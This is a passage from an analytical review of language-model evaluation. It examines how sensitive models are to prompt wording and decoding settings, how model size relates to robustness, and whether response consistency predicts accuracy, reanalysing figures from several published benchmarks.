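The same design works for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model has a chance $p_s$ of solving a problem under style $s$ and $p_t$ under style $t$. Two independent samples from style $s$ differ in correctness with probability $2p_s(1-p_s)$, and likewise for $t$. Samples from different styles differ with probability $p_s(1-p_t) + p_t(1-p_s)$. Subtracting the average of the two same-style figures from the last one leaves

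$$(p_s - p_t)^2.$$

The extra disagreement is therefore zero if style leaves the chance of success unchanged, however random the individual answers are.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran this control for reworded problems. Four models answered about 400 problems from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. The exception was Llama 3.1-8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3-8B's repeated answers differed in 6.6% of cases and its answers to different wordings in 17.2%. By the formula above, the extra 10.6 points correspond to a root-mean-square difference of 33 points in the chance of success between two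 wordings. So wording had an effect there, but more than a third of the disagreement between wordings would have occurred even if the wording had stayed the same.

Changing the wording between attempts also made a model's results vary more than repeating the same wording did. Over five attempts, using five wordings instead of one raised the share of problems solved at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the share solved every time by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

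This is the best available evidence that wording effects are more than sampling noise, but it doesn't fill the gap in *RCScore*. Faghih and colleagues reworded the problems, which changes more than the grammatical form of an instruction, and they compared correctness rather than the similarity of whole responses. Random sampling may well change the text of a response more than it changes the answer. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini repeatedly rephrased its own output, and switching between greedy decoding and sampling changed the number of distinct sentences much more than switching between two prompts did.

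How much it matters to sample each prompt more than once also depends on what is being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) breaks down the variation in models' creative output by source. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. With only one sample per prompt, much of that 34% could have been mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

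Some large recent studies still don't measure how much answers vary between runs of the same prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to prompt changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and paraphrases. They ran each version once, so, as they acknowledge, their figure is an upper limit that includes any randomness between runs. By contrast, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures both sources of variation, using ten random seeds for sampling noise and 30 prompt variants at temperature 0 for wording.

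Decoding settings can also change how sensitive a model is to wording, apart from any random variation they add. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right, and they can fill in one token per step or several in parallel. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports that parallel decoding made both the text and the accuracy vary more between nearly identical templates.

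### Gemma 3-12B: more consistent and less accurate

Greedy decoding raised average accuracy for most of the models Jang and colleagues tested, including seven of ten on MATH-500 and eight of ten on GSM8K, though Gemma 3-12B was a notable exception.

| Gemma 3-12B | CRS, sampling | CRS, greedy | Mean accuracy, sampling | Mean accuracy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.36 | 0.57 | 22.5% | 3.3% |
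| MATH-500 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.36 | 0.41 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.57 | 92.0% | 90.3% |

The drop on MATH-500 was between 18 and 22 points under every style, or roughly 100 of the 500 problems, which is too large to be due to chance. On AIME the model solved six or seven problems per style with sampling and one with greedy decoding. On both benchmarks its responses became more alike, but far fewer were right. Greedy decoding had a similar but smaller effect on Gemma 3-4B, whose CRS on GSM8K rose from 0.52 to 0.57 while its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 85.7%.

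Jang and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible cause is that greedy decoding sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, which could make responses more similar and also keep the model from reaching an answer. Another is the 2,048-token limit, which would cut off long solutions before the answer line. That would fit the results, since the losses were concentrated in competition mathematics, where solutions tend to be long. But the same limit applied to sampling and to the other Gemma models, and neither Gemma 3-4B nor Gemma 3-27B lost more than half a point on MATH-500. The limit could therefore be the cause only if greedy decoding made this one model's solutions much longer. A third possibility is a technical fault in the greedy runs. Examining the responses, or just their lengths, would help decide among these explanations.

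Whatever the cause, the case shows that changing the settings can make answers both more similar and less accurate. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models the same question several times and similarly found that more consistent answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

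Even greedy decoding can produce different text for the same prompt, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 rounds to 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 is missing from any later sum.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis, explains why the order of the sums varies between identical requests. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but on a typical server, the calculations that produce a response repeat exactly if the whole batch is the same.

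Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen 3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. The problem persists in ordinary use. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, from November 2026, describes the same prompt giving different tokens when it is run alone and in a batch.

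The number format also affects stability. Models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 or FP16, which round differently. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared greedy output in the two formats on identical hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of the texts differed, depending on the model and task. For one small model, 59 of 100 GSM8K solutions diverged, and in 30 of those the two most likely tokens were exactly tied in BF16. Switching formats changed whether Qwen 2.5-3B's final answer was correct on 19% of GSM8K problems, though the prompts omitted the model's usual chat format, which may have made its answers less stable than normal. On a programming benchmark, only 26% of the same model's outputs were identical in both formats, but 98% had the same result when run.

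Correctness changes much less often when the same set-up is run twice. Faghih and colleagues repeated 6,596 greedy GSM8K runs with each of three models, one of them in two modes. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The BenchDrift results imply a failure rate of roughly 4% per rewording, which probably includes some changes of this kind, but they are too rare to account for most of it.

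Hardware and batch size matter more for the small differences between instruction styles. Yuan and colleagues tested two of the models in *RCScore* on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and the same 2,048-token limit, changing only the hardware and batch size. In BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.83 points for Qwen 2.5-7B and 0.94 for Llama 3.1-8B. The accuracies published in *RCScore* have standard deviations of 0.86 and 0.89 across the four instruction styles. For these two models, changing the style therefore moved MATH-500 accuracy about as much as changing the hardware and batch size did. On AIME, the spread was 4.2 and 3.2 points across styles, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 across hardware and batch sizes, but the spread across styles amounts to only about one problem.

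Greedy decoding isn't always available. Users can set any temperature for reasoning models with open weights, such as Qwen 3 in its thinking mode, because they can run the token selection themselves. For models available only as a service, the provider decides which settings users can change, and these can differ between models and reasoning modes. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, but for GPT-5 they report only a reasoning level, "minimal", and no temperature. Users who can't set the temperature have to repeat the same prompt to find out how much of a difference between two wordings is noise.

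## Are larger and more capable models less affected by wording?

When an instruction is reworded, larger models clearly switch answers on fewer questions than smaller models do. Results are mixed on whether their average accuracy also changes less and whether their responses read more alike.

### Similarity of the text

Jang and colleagues report that larger models respond more consistently across instruction styles. They cite AIME with sampling, where Cross-Response Similarity (CRS) was 0.31 for Llama 3.2-3B and 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B. The table gives CRS for all ten models under greedy decoding.

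| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
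| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Only the Llama models fit the claim on every benchmark, with CRS rising with each increase in size. Size may not be the only cause, because the three Llama models come from different releases. Gemma's largest model has a much higher CRS than its smallest on GSM8K, but a slightly lower one on AIME. Qwen's average CRS hardly changes between 3B and 72B. On GSM8K, its CRS falls with each increase in size, from 0.59 to 0.52, while its mean accuracy rises from 85% to 93%.

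The exceptions are different with sampling. Qwen 2.5-7B has a lower CRS than the 3B model on all four benchmarks, although the 72B model has a higher CRS than the 3B model on all of them. Llama 3.3-70B scores slightly below Llama 3.2-3B on GSM8K.

The developer seems to matter about as much as the size. Gemma 3-4B has a higher average CRS under greedy decoding than Qwen 2.5-72B, which has 18 times as many parameters. A model that lays out every solution the same way will probably score high on CRS at any size.

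### Swings in average accuracy

The next table compares the smallest model in each family (3B or 4B) with the largest (27B to 72B) in the same experiment. The gap is the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst style with sampling, averaged over the three families.

| Benchmark | Mean accuracy, smallest | Mean accuracy, largest | Gap, smallest (points) | Gap, largest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
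| AIME | 5% | 24% | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3% | 6% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| MATH-500 | 54% | 70% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 82% | 93% | 4.4 | 0.9 |

The larger models vary less on GSM8K and more on AIME. Much of this difference comes from how close the models are to 0% or 100%. If a model has the same chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

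The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%. Under another style, scores near 0% have little room to fall and scores near 100% have little room to rise. The standard deviation about doubles between 5% and 24% accuracy, which would account for the wider AIME gap.

On GSM8K, the same formula predicts that the gap should shrink by about a third, but it shrank by almost 80%, so the larger models do seem steadier there. But most of the improvement comes from two small models with large gaps, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen 2.5-3B. Under greedy decoding, the average gap fell by only one point, from 1.6 to 0.6.

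### Answer flips in six sizes of one model

Faghih and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of sizes because they tested six models from one family, Qwen 3, with and without long reasoning before the answer. On GSM8K, the original outcome differed from the majority outcome across all wordings 17.7% of the time for the smallest model and about 4% of the time for the largest.

High accuracy also limits this measure, because a model that is nearly always right can't have many mismatches. The table therefore includes the mismatch rate expected if the two outcomes were independent. This rate is $a(1-m) + m(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy on the original wording and $m$ is the share of problems with a right majority.

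| Qwen 3 size | Accuracy, original wording | Mismatch rate | Expected if unrelated | Mismatch rate with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 17.7% | 47.4% | 12.5% |
| 1.7B | 83.1% | 11.4% | 29.2% | 7.2% |
| 4B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| 8B | 93.2% | 4.8% | 14.1% | 2.8% |
| 14B | 94.6% | 3.3% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| 32B | 94.2% | 4.1% | 12.5% | 3.1% |

The largest model is steadier than the smallest even relative to the expected mismatch rates, but by much less than the raw fall in mismatches suggests. With only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the mismatch rate was 18.8% for the 0.6B model and 2.9% for the 32B model, or about 40% and 25% of the expected rates. With all paraphrases, the shares of the expected rates are closer, at 37% and 33%, but faulty paraphrases inflate the larger model's rate more.

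Long reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, the 4B model with reasoning was about as consistent as the 32B model without it. The effect was greater on MATH-500, where the 32B model's rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1%. The TruthfulQA results are less certain because the reasoning runs cover fewer questions (275 instead of 388 for the 32B model).

Some of the remaining instability may come from faulty paraphrases rather than from the models. With reasoning, each of the four larger models solved all or all but one of about 140 MATH-500 problems in the original wording, but got exactly three of them wrong in most paraphrases. Faulty paraphrases of three problems would produce this pattern, although the published figures don't show whether every model missed the same three.

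### Why SimpleQA shows no such fall

On SimpleQA's factual questions, the mismatch rate was 9.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 21.8% for the 1.7B model and 15.0% for the largest. The smallest model looks the most stable because it rarely tried to answer. It did not attempt 90% of the questions in their original wording, and it got none right.

The larger models attempted more questions, so they had more opportunities to switch between a wrong answer and no answer, which counts as a mismatch. The 32B model left only 28% of questions unattempted but answered 4% correctly. Its mismatch rate was 15.0%, of which only about 2 percentage points were changes between a correct answer and a wrong or missing one. The benchmark is so hard for these models that it can't show whether size makes correct answers more stable.

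Long reasoning raised the mismatch rate on SimpleQA for four of the six model sizes. The 0.6B model's rate rose the most, from 9.1% to 28.4%, because reasoning led it to attempt 62% of the questions instead of 10%.

The same problem affects comparisons between stronger models. GPT-4.1-mini had a mismatch rate of 6.9%, about half of GPT-4.1's 13.9%. But GPT-4.1-mini attempted nearly every question and got 80% of them wrong, so its outcome often stayed "incorrect" when the wording changed.

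### Paraphrased multiple-choice questions

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, compared sizes within the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 3 families. Each multiple-choice question had its original wording and two paraphrases, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models answered each wording with the options in eight different orders, so a model has an accuracy for each wording of each question. Choi took the standard deviation of those three accuracies and averaged it over all questions:

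$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2(\text{average standard deviation}).$$

The average standard deviation halves each time this score rises by 1. The table converts the published scores back into standard deviations, in percentage points, so lower values mean less variation.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 10.4 | 7.4 |
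| Mistral-7B | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 11.4 | 6.1 |

The large improvement from Llama 3.1-8B to 70B is misleading. Choi selected only questions that the 8B model answered correctly in every order under one or two of the three wordings. The 8B model was therefore inconsistent on every question in the benchmark, and any other model would probably look more consistent.

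In most of the remaining comparisons, the larger model was steadier. Llama 3.1-405B was steadier than the 70B model on mathematics, but hardly so on general knowledge. The larger Mistral model did better on both. The exception is Qwen3-4B, which was steadier than the 30B model on mathematics and slightly more accurate (94.2% against 93.5%). The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total size overstates the difference between the two.

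Training can also make small models less sensitive to wording. Choi trained three small models to restate each question and check that their answers stayed the same. The training lowered the standard deviation in five of six cases. For Llama 3.1-8B on general knowledge, it fell from 22.0 to 16.2 points, still well above the 70B model's 10.7. On mathematics, the same model also became steadier, but its accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%.

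### The case that size does not help

An earlier experiment gives better evidence than BenchDrift that larger models are not less affected by wording. BenchDrift's result that the strongest models lose most from rewording largely follows from how it is calculated. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) took a varied set of user requests and tested ten paraphrases of each. GPT-4 drafted the paraphrases and people revised them. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the probability that each response was better than its own. The table shows the results for two model families, in percent.

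| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across wordings | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.5 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.0 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 36.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 19.1 | 8.7 | 62.4 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models follow instructions better but not more robustly. The spread of scores across wordings didn't shrink with size, but all the average scores are low, and scores have more room to vary as their average moves away from zero. From Llama-2-7B to 70B, the greatest standard deviation possible at the average score rises by about 15%, and the observed one rose by 17%. So the Llama results show no improvement with size and no real deterioration. Gemma's spread grew by 62%, about twice as much as its higher average would explain.

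The best and worst scores also exaggerate the effect of any one wording, because Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst of eleven versions separately for each request. Random variation alone would produce a gap between scores picked this way. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording on 13% of the requests, compared with about 9% expected by chance. Either the two models have trouble with different wordings, or much of the gap is noise in the responses and the judge's scores.

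*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites Cao and colleagues, among others, for the view that increasing a model's size does little to reduce its sensitivity to phrasing. In Sadrieh's own tests, on four models of two sizes, 54% of the variability on single examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example. A phrasing that helped on one example could hurt on another, so finding that a larger model's average varies less with phrasing doesn't show that its individual answers are steadier.

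### Following instructions exactly

Even strong models scored much lower on a more recent benchmark, IFEval++, than on the original IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, added nine variations of each prompt and counted a success only if a model satisfied all ten versions. Across 46 models, the score fell by between 18.3% and 61.8% of its original value.

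| Model | Original prompt | All ten versions | Original and three rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 41.4% |

Only three of the nine variations are rephrasings. Three others add a requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, and the last three change the task or its requirement, such as from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model may fail one of these because the new task is harder, rather than because of its wording. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from 600 words to 610 made many responses fail.

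With rephrasings alone, GPT-5 lost 5.7% of its original score and Qwen3-0.6B lost 28.6%. These losses are smaller mainly because a model needs only four successes instead of ten. GPT-5 lost 9.8% with the added requirements, also three per prompt, and 7.5% with the changed tasks.

These results suggest that more capable models are less affected by wording. If failures were independent, GPT-5 would fail about 2% of the rephrasings of prompts it had handled correctly, and Qwen3-0.6B about 11%. But accuracy on the original prompts does not fully predict reliability across rephrasings. Gemma 3-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts, and seventh when a model had to succeed on all ten versions of a prompt.

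### Recent reasoning models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and a third told it to reply with only a letter. These prompts change the role, the method and the form of the answer, so they differ more than prompts that vary only in instruction style.

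| Model | Simple request | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

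None of the eight models showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the prompts. Ku also tested whether the differences were reliably smaller than 2 percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed this test in all nine comparisons, and the two small models passed it in none.

This doesn't show that the small models are more sensitive to the prompt, because the test is much easier to pass when accuracy is near 100%. With 1,037 questions, the standard error of a score is about 1.5 points at 57% accuracy and 0.3 points at 99%.

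A single exam of 77 questions gave a misleading result for the distilled Llama 8B model. The model scored 53.2% with the simple request and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, and the difference across the three prompts was significant (p = 0.01). On the 1,037 questions, its scores differed by at most 1.5 points.

Ku does not report how many answers changed between prompts, but GPT-5's high accuracy limits how many could have. It got about 1.2% of the questions wrong with the simple request and 1.4% with the letter-only prompt, so at most about 2.6% changed between right and wrong. For the distilled 7B model, the same calculation gives a limit of more than 80%, even though its two scores were almost identical. GPT-5's results are therefore good evidence that its answers were stable on this exam, but a harder exam, on which it made more mistakes, could still reveal sensitivity to wording. These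 models are no longer the strongest available, so the results may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

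## Are models with more consistent responses more accurate?

Jang and colleagues report that models with more consistent responses are more accurate. For ten models on each of four benchmarks, they compared CRS, the similarity of a model's responses across the four styles, with its average accuracy over the same styles. Across the 40 pairs of values, the correlation was 0.73 under greedy decoding and 0.66 with sampling, where 1 would mean that accuracy and CRS rise together in a straight line. Lexicality, the vocabulary part of CRS, had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy under greedy decoding, and the parts for grammar and order of content had correlations of 0.68 and 0.66. Rank correlations were about the same, so a few extreme values can't explain the correlations.

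Jang and colleagues take this to mean that a model good at solving problems also explains its solutions more consistently. They call consistency a valuable proxy for accuracy and reliability, but acknowledge that it doesn't directly measure what happens inside a model. Such a proxy would be useful because CRS can be computed without knowing any correct answers. The measure also doesn't guarantee this result, since a model can word four correct solutions very differently.

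To choose a model this way, though, one needs to know whether the more consistent of two models is more accurate on the same problems. The correlation over 40 pairs doesn't isolate this, because it also reflects whether models score higher on the benchmarks where their responses are more alike.

### The correlation within each benchmark

Jang and colleagues published every value needed to separate the two questions. The first row of the table below reproduces their result, and the other rows are new calculations from the same data.

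| Correlation between CRS and mean accuracy | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 pairs | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| AIME only | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| MATH-500 only | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond only | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K only | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| All 40 pairs, after subtracting each benchmark's mean | 0.38 | 0.44 |

All eight correlations within single benchmarks are positive, but most are well below the published figures. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to reach p < 0.05. Only MATH-500 reaches this threshold, exceeding it with sampling and roughly equalling it under greedy decoding. The small number of models also makes the confidence intervals wide. The 95% interval for AIME under greedy decoding runs from −0.54 to 0.70, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative.

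The last row makes better use of the data by pooling all 40 pairs of accuracy and CRS values after subtracting each benchmark's averages. This compares each model only with other models on the same benchmark. The correlation falls to about 0.4. For vocabulary under greedy decoding, it falls from 0.79 to 0.49. If the 40 pairs were independent, correlations of 0.38 and 0.44 would both be significant (p = 0.02 and 0.006), but all 40 come from the same ten models, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values indicate.

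Under greedy decoding, 172 pairs of models had different CRS values on the same benchmark. The model with the higher CRS was more accurate in 105 of these pairs, or 61%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share ranged from 51% on AIME to 73% on MATH-500.

CRS does better at picking out the single best model, with one bad failure.

| Benchmark | Highest CRS under greedy decoding | Its mean accuracy | Accuracy rank among the ten |
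|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemma 3-12B | 3% | last |
| MATH-500 | Gemma 3-27B | 77% | first |
| GPQA-Diamond | Llama 3.3-70B | 7% | first |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3-27B | 94% | first |

The three successes involve only two models, both fairly large, so they aren't three independent confirmations. The failure involves the model whose accuracy collapsed under greedy decoding while its responses became more alike. Leaving it out raises the AIME correlation from 0.13 to 0.53 and the combined correlation from 0.38 to 0.57. If a technical fault caused the collapse, 0.57 may be the better estimate, but a user without the correct answers couldn't know to leave this model out.

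### Why pooling the benchmarks raises the correlation

Most of the published correlation comes from differences between the benchmarks. These are the averages over all ten models under greedy decoding:

| Benchmark | Mean accuracy | Mean CRS |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.4% | 0.46 |
| AIME | 15.0% | 0.48 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | 88.7% | 0.60 |

The two columns are almost perfectly correlated. Easy problems tend to produce high scores and similar solutions whichever model solves them. A grade-school problem usually has one obvious series of steps, so four correct solutions will probably look alike. A competition problem allows several approaches and many different mistakes.

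To see how much these differences contribute, let $x_{bm}$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ and $y_{bm}$ its CRS. The numerator of the correlation, which measures how far the two vary together, splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{b,m}(x_{bm}-\bar{x})(y_{bm}-\bar{y}) = \sum_{b,m}(x_{bm}-\bar{x}_b)(y_{bm}-\bar{y}_b) + 10\sum_{b}(\bar{x}_b-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y}),$$

where $\bar{x}_b$ and $\bar{y}_b$ are the averages for one benchmark, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over everything. The first part compares models on the same benchmark, and the second compares the four benchmarks. Under greedy decoding, with accuracy in percentage points, the total is 82.9, of which 6.4 comes from the models and 76.5 from the benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore account for 92% of it, and for 88% with sampling.

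If consistency had no relation to accuracy among models on the same benchmark, the pooled correlation would still be 0.68 under greedy decoding and 0.58 with sampling. The published values of 0.73 and 0.66 are therefore only slightly higher than task differences alone would produce. Jang and colleagues report p-values below 0.00001 for both correlations, which rule out chance as an explanation but not differences between tasks.

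Models also answer harder problems less consistently within a single benchmark. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran nine open models five times on the MATH problems at temperature 0.7, changing only the random seed. Across seeds, 85% of the predictions were identical at the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, but only 29.6% were at the hardest. Instruction style does not explain this difference, since the prompt never changed.

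Besides difficulty, the four benchmarks also differ in subject and probably in solution length, which affects text similarity on its own. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that every model was least consistent on MATH, and suggest that this is partly because MATH requires a whole answer instead of a letter. Four benchmarks are too few to tell how much each of these factors contributes to the pattern.

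*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested whether a model was right less often on questions where its actions varied more between runs, after adjusting for question difficulty. Four models answered 200 questions by taking a series of actions, and the paper measured each question's difficulty by how often all four models got it right. The correlation between variation and accuracy was moderate for the Gemini model (−0.49), weak for GPT-5 and Llama (both −0.16) and close to zero for Claude (0.01).

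### What could explain the remaining link

Since all ten models face the same problems on a given benchmark, difficulty can't explain why the more accurate ones tend to have a higher CRS. Averaging each model's scores over the four benchmarks cancels out some of the random variation and makes this tendency easier to see. Across the ten averages, the correlation between CRS and accuracy is 0.71 under greedy decoding (p = 0.02) and 0.61 with sampling (p = 0.06). These correlations are the best support in the published data for the claim, and they suggest that CRS and accuracy really are related among these models.

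Model size may affect both consistency and accuracy, since larger models are generally more accurate and, in two of the three families, more consistent. Adjusting the benchmark-by-benchmark comparison for the logarithm of model size lowers the correlation from 0.38 to 0.22 under greedy decoding and from 0.44 to 0.27 with sampling. For the ten models' averages, it falls from 0.71 to 0.50 under greedy decoding and from 0.61 to 0.38 with sampling. None of the adjusted correlations is significant. CRS may therefore add little to model size as a guide to which of two models is more accurate, although ten models are too few to rule out a useful effect.

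Larger models aren't always more stable, however. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten open instruction-trained models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. The correlation between a model's size and how much its accuracy varied across prompts ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the benchmark. With ten models, none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero, and they concern accuracy rather than the text of responses.

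The ten models in *RCScore* also come from only three developers. Models in one family share much of their training and probably present their answers in similar ways, so these ten provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would. The link between CRS and accuracy also seems to differ between families. Larger Llama models have higher CRS and higher accuracy. Average accuracy under greedy decoding rises from 38% for the smallest Qwen model to 48% for the largest, but CRS hardly changes. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-72B has the lowest CRS of all ten models and the third-highest accuracy.

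The GPQA-Diamond correlations are weak evidence because no model scored above 9% in any style. Under greedy decoding, the weakest model averaged about 4 correct answers out of 198 and the strongest about 15, so a few lucky answers could considerably change how the models rank.

Response length alone could produce a link between consistency and accuracy. Long solutions have more places to diverge, which makes them less similar, and some may hit the 2,048-token limit before giving an answer, which lowers accuracy. A model that writes long solutions would then score low on both measures, even if it could solve the problems. There is no way to check whether this happened without the response lengths.

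### When consistency is measured by answers

No one seems to have published a direct replication or critique of the correlation since *RCScore* appeared in November 2025. Several other studies compare models' consistency with their accuracy, but most measure whether a model's answers agree, not whether the full text of its responses does. A positive correlation between answer agreement and accuracy is partly automatic, since a model that is nearly always right can't change its answers often.

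*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and consistency across 14 models. The models judged whether conclusions followed from their premises in 40 arguments, each presented in four versions: the original, one with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons" in place of the meaningful ones, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. A model counted as consistent on an argument if it gave the same verdict on all four versions. A model that judges 158 of the 160 items correctly must therefore be consistent on at least 38 of the 40 arguments, or 95%. Some of the models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on logical validity, so their consistency had to be high.

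The paraphrase experiment by Faghih and colleagues, which covers 13 models, allows a correction for this. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the original wording and its mismatch rate, calculated from the published tables, is −0.96 on GSM8K, −0.95 on TruthfulQA, −0.75 on MATH-500 and 0.11 on SimpleQA. A negative correlation means that more accurate models were more consistent, so the first three results look like strong confirmation.

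For the two mathematics benchmarks, much of the automatic part of the correlation can be removed by dividing each mismatch rate by the rate expected if the original and majority outcomes were unrelated, as in the comparison of Qwen 3 sizes. The correlation on GSM8K then weakens from −0.96 to −0.66, which is still significant with 13 models, and the correlation on MATH-500 disappears (0.05). Both correlations may be stronger than these figures suggest, because faulty paraphrases raise the adjusted rates of the best models most. The MATH-500 result is especially uncertain because it is based on only about 150 problems.

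The TruthfulQA figure has a different weakness. Many of the mismatches it counts are changes between a wrong answer and no answer, and a less accurate model has more chances to make such changes.

### Models that are consistently wrong

Weak models can be very consistent too. Lunardi and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with the share of questions on which it chose the same option in all six wordings. For models of up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, so less accurate models tended to be more consistent. For larger models, it was 0.79. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer regardless of the wording because they understand little of the question, but add that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of these models are also the most often wrong.

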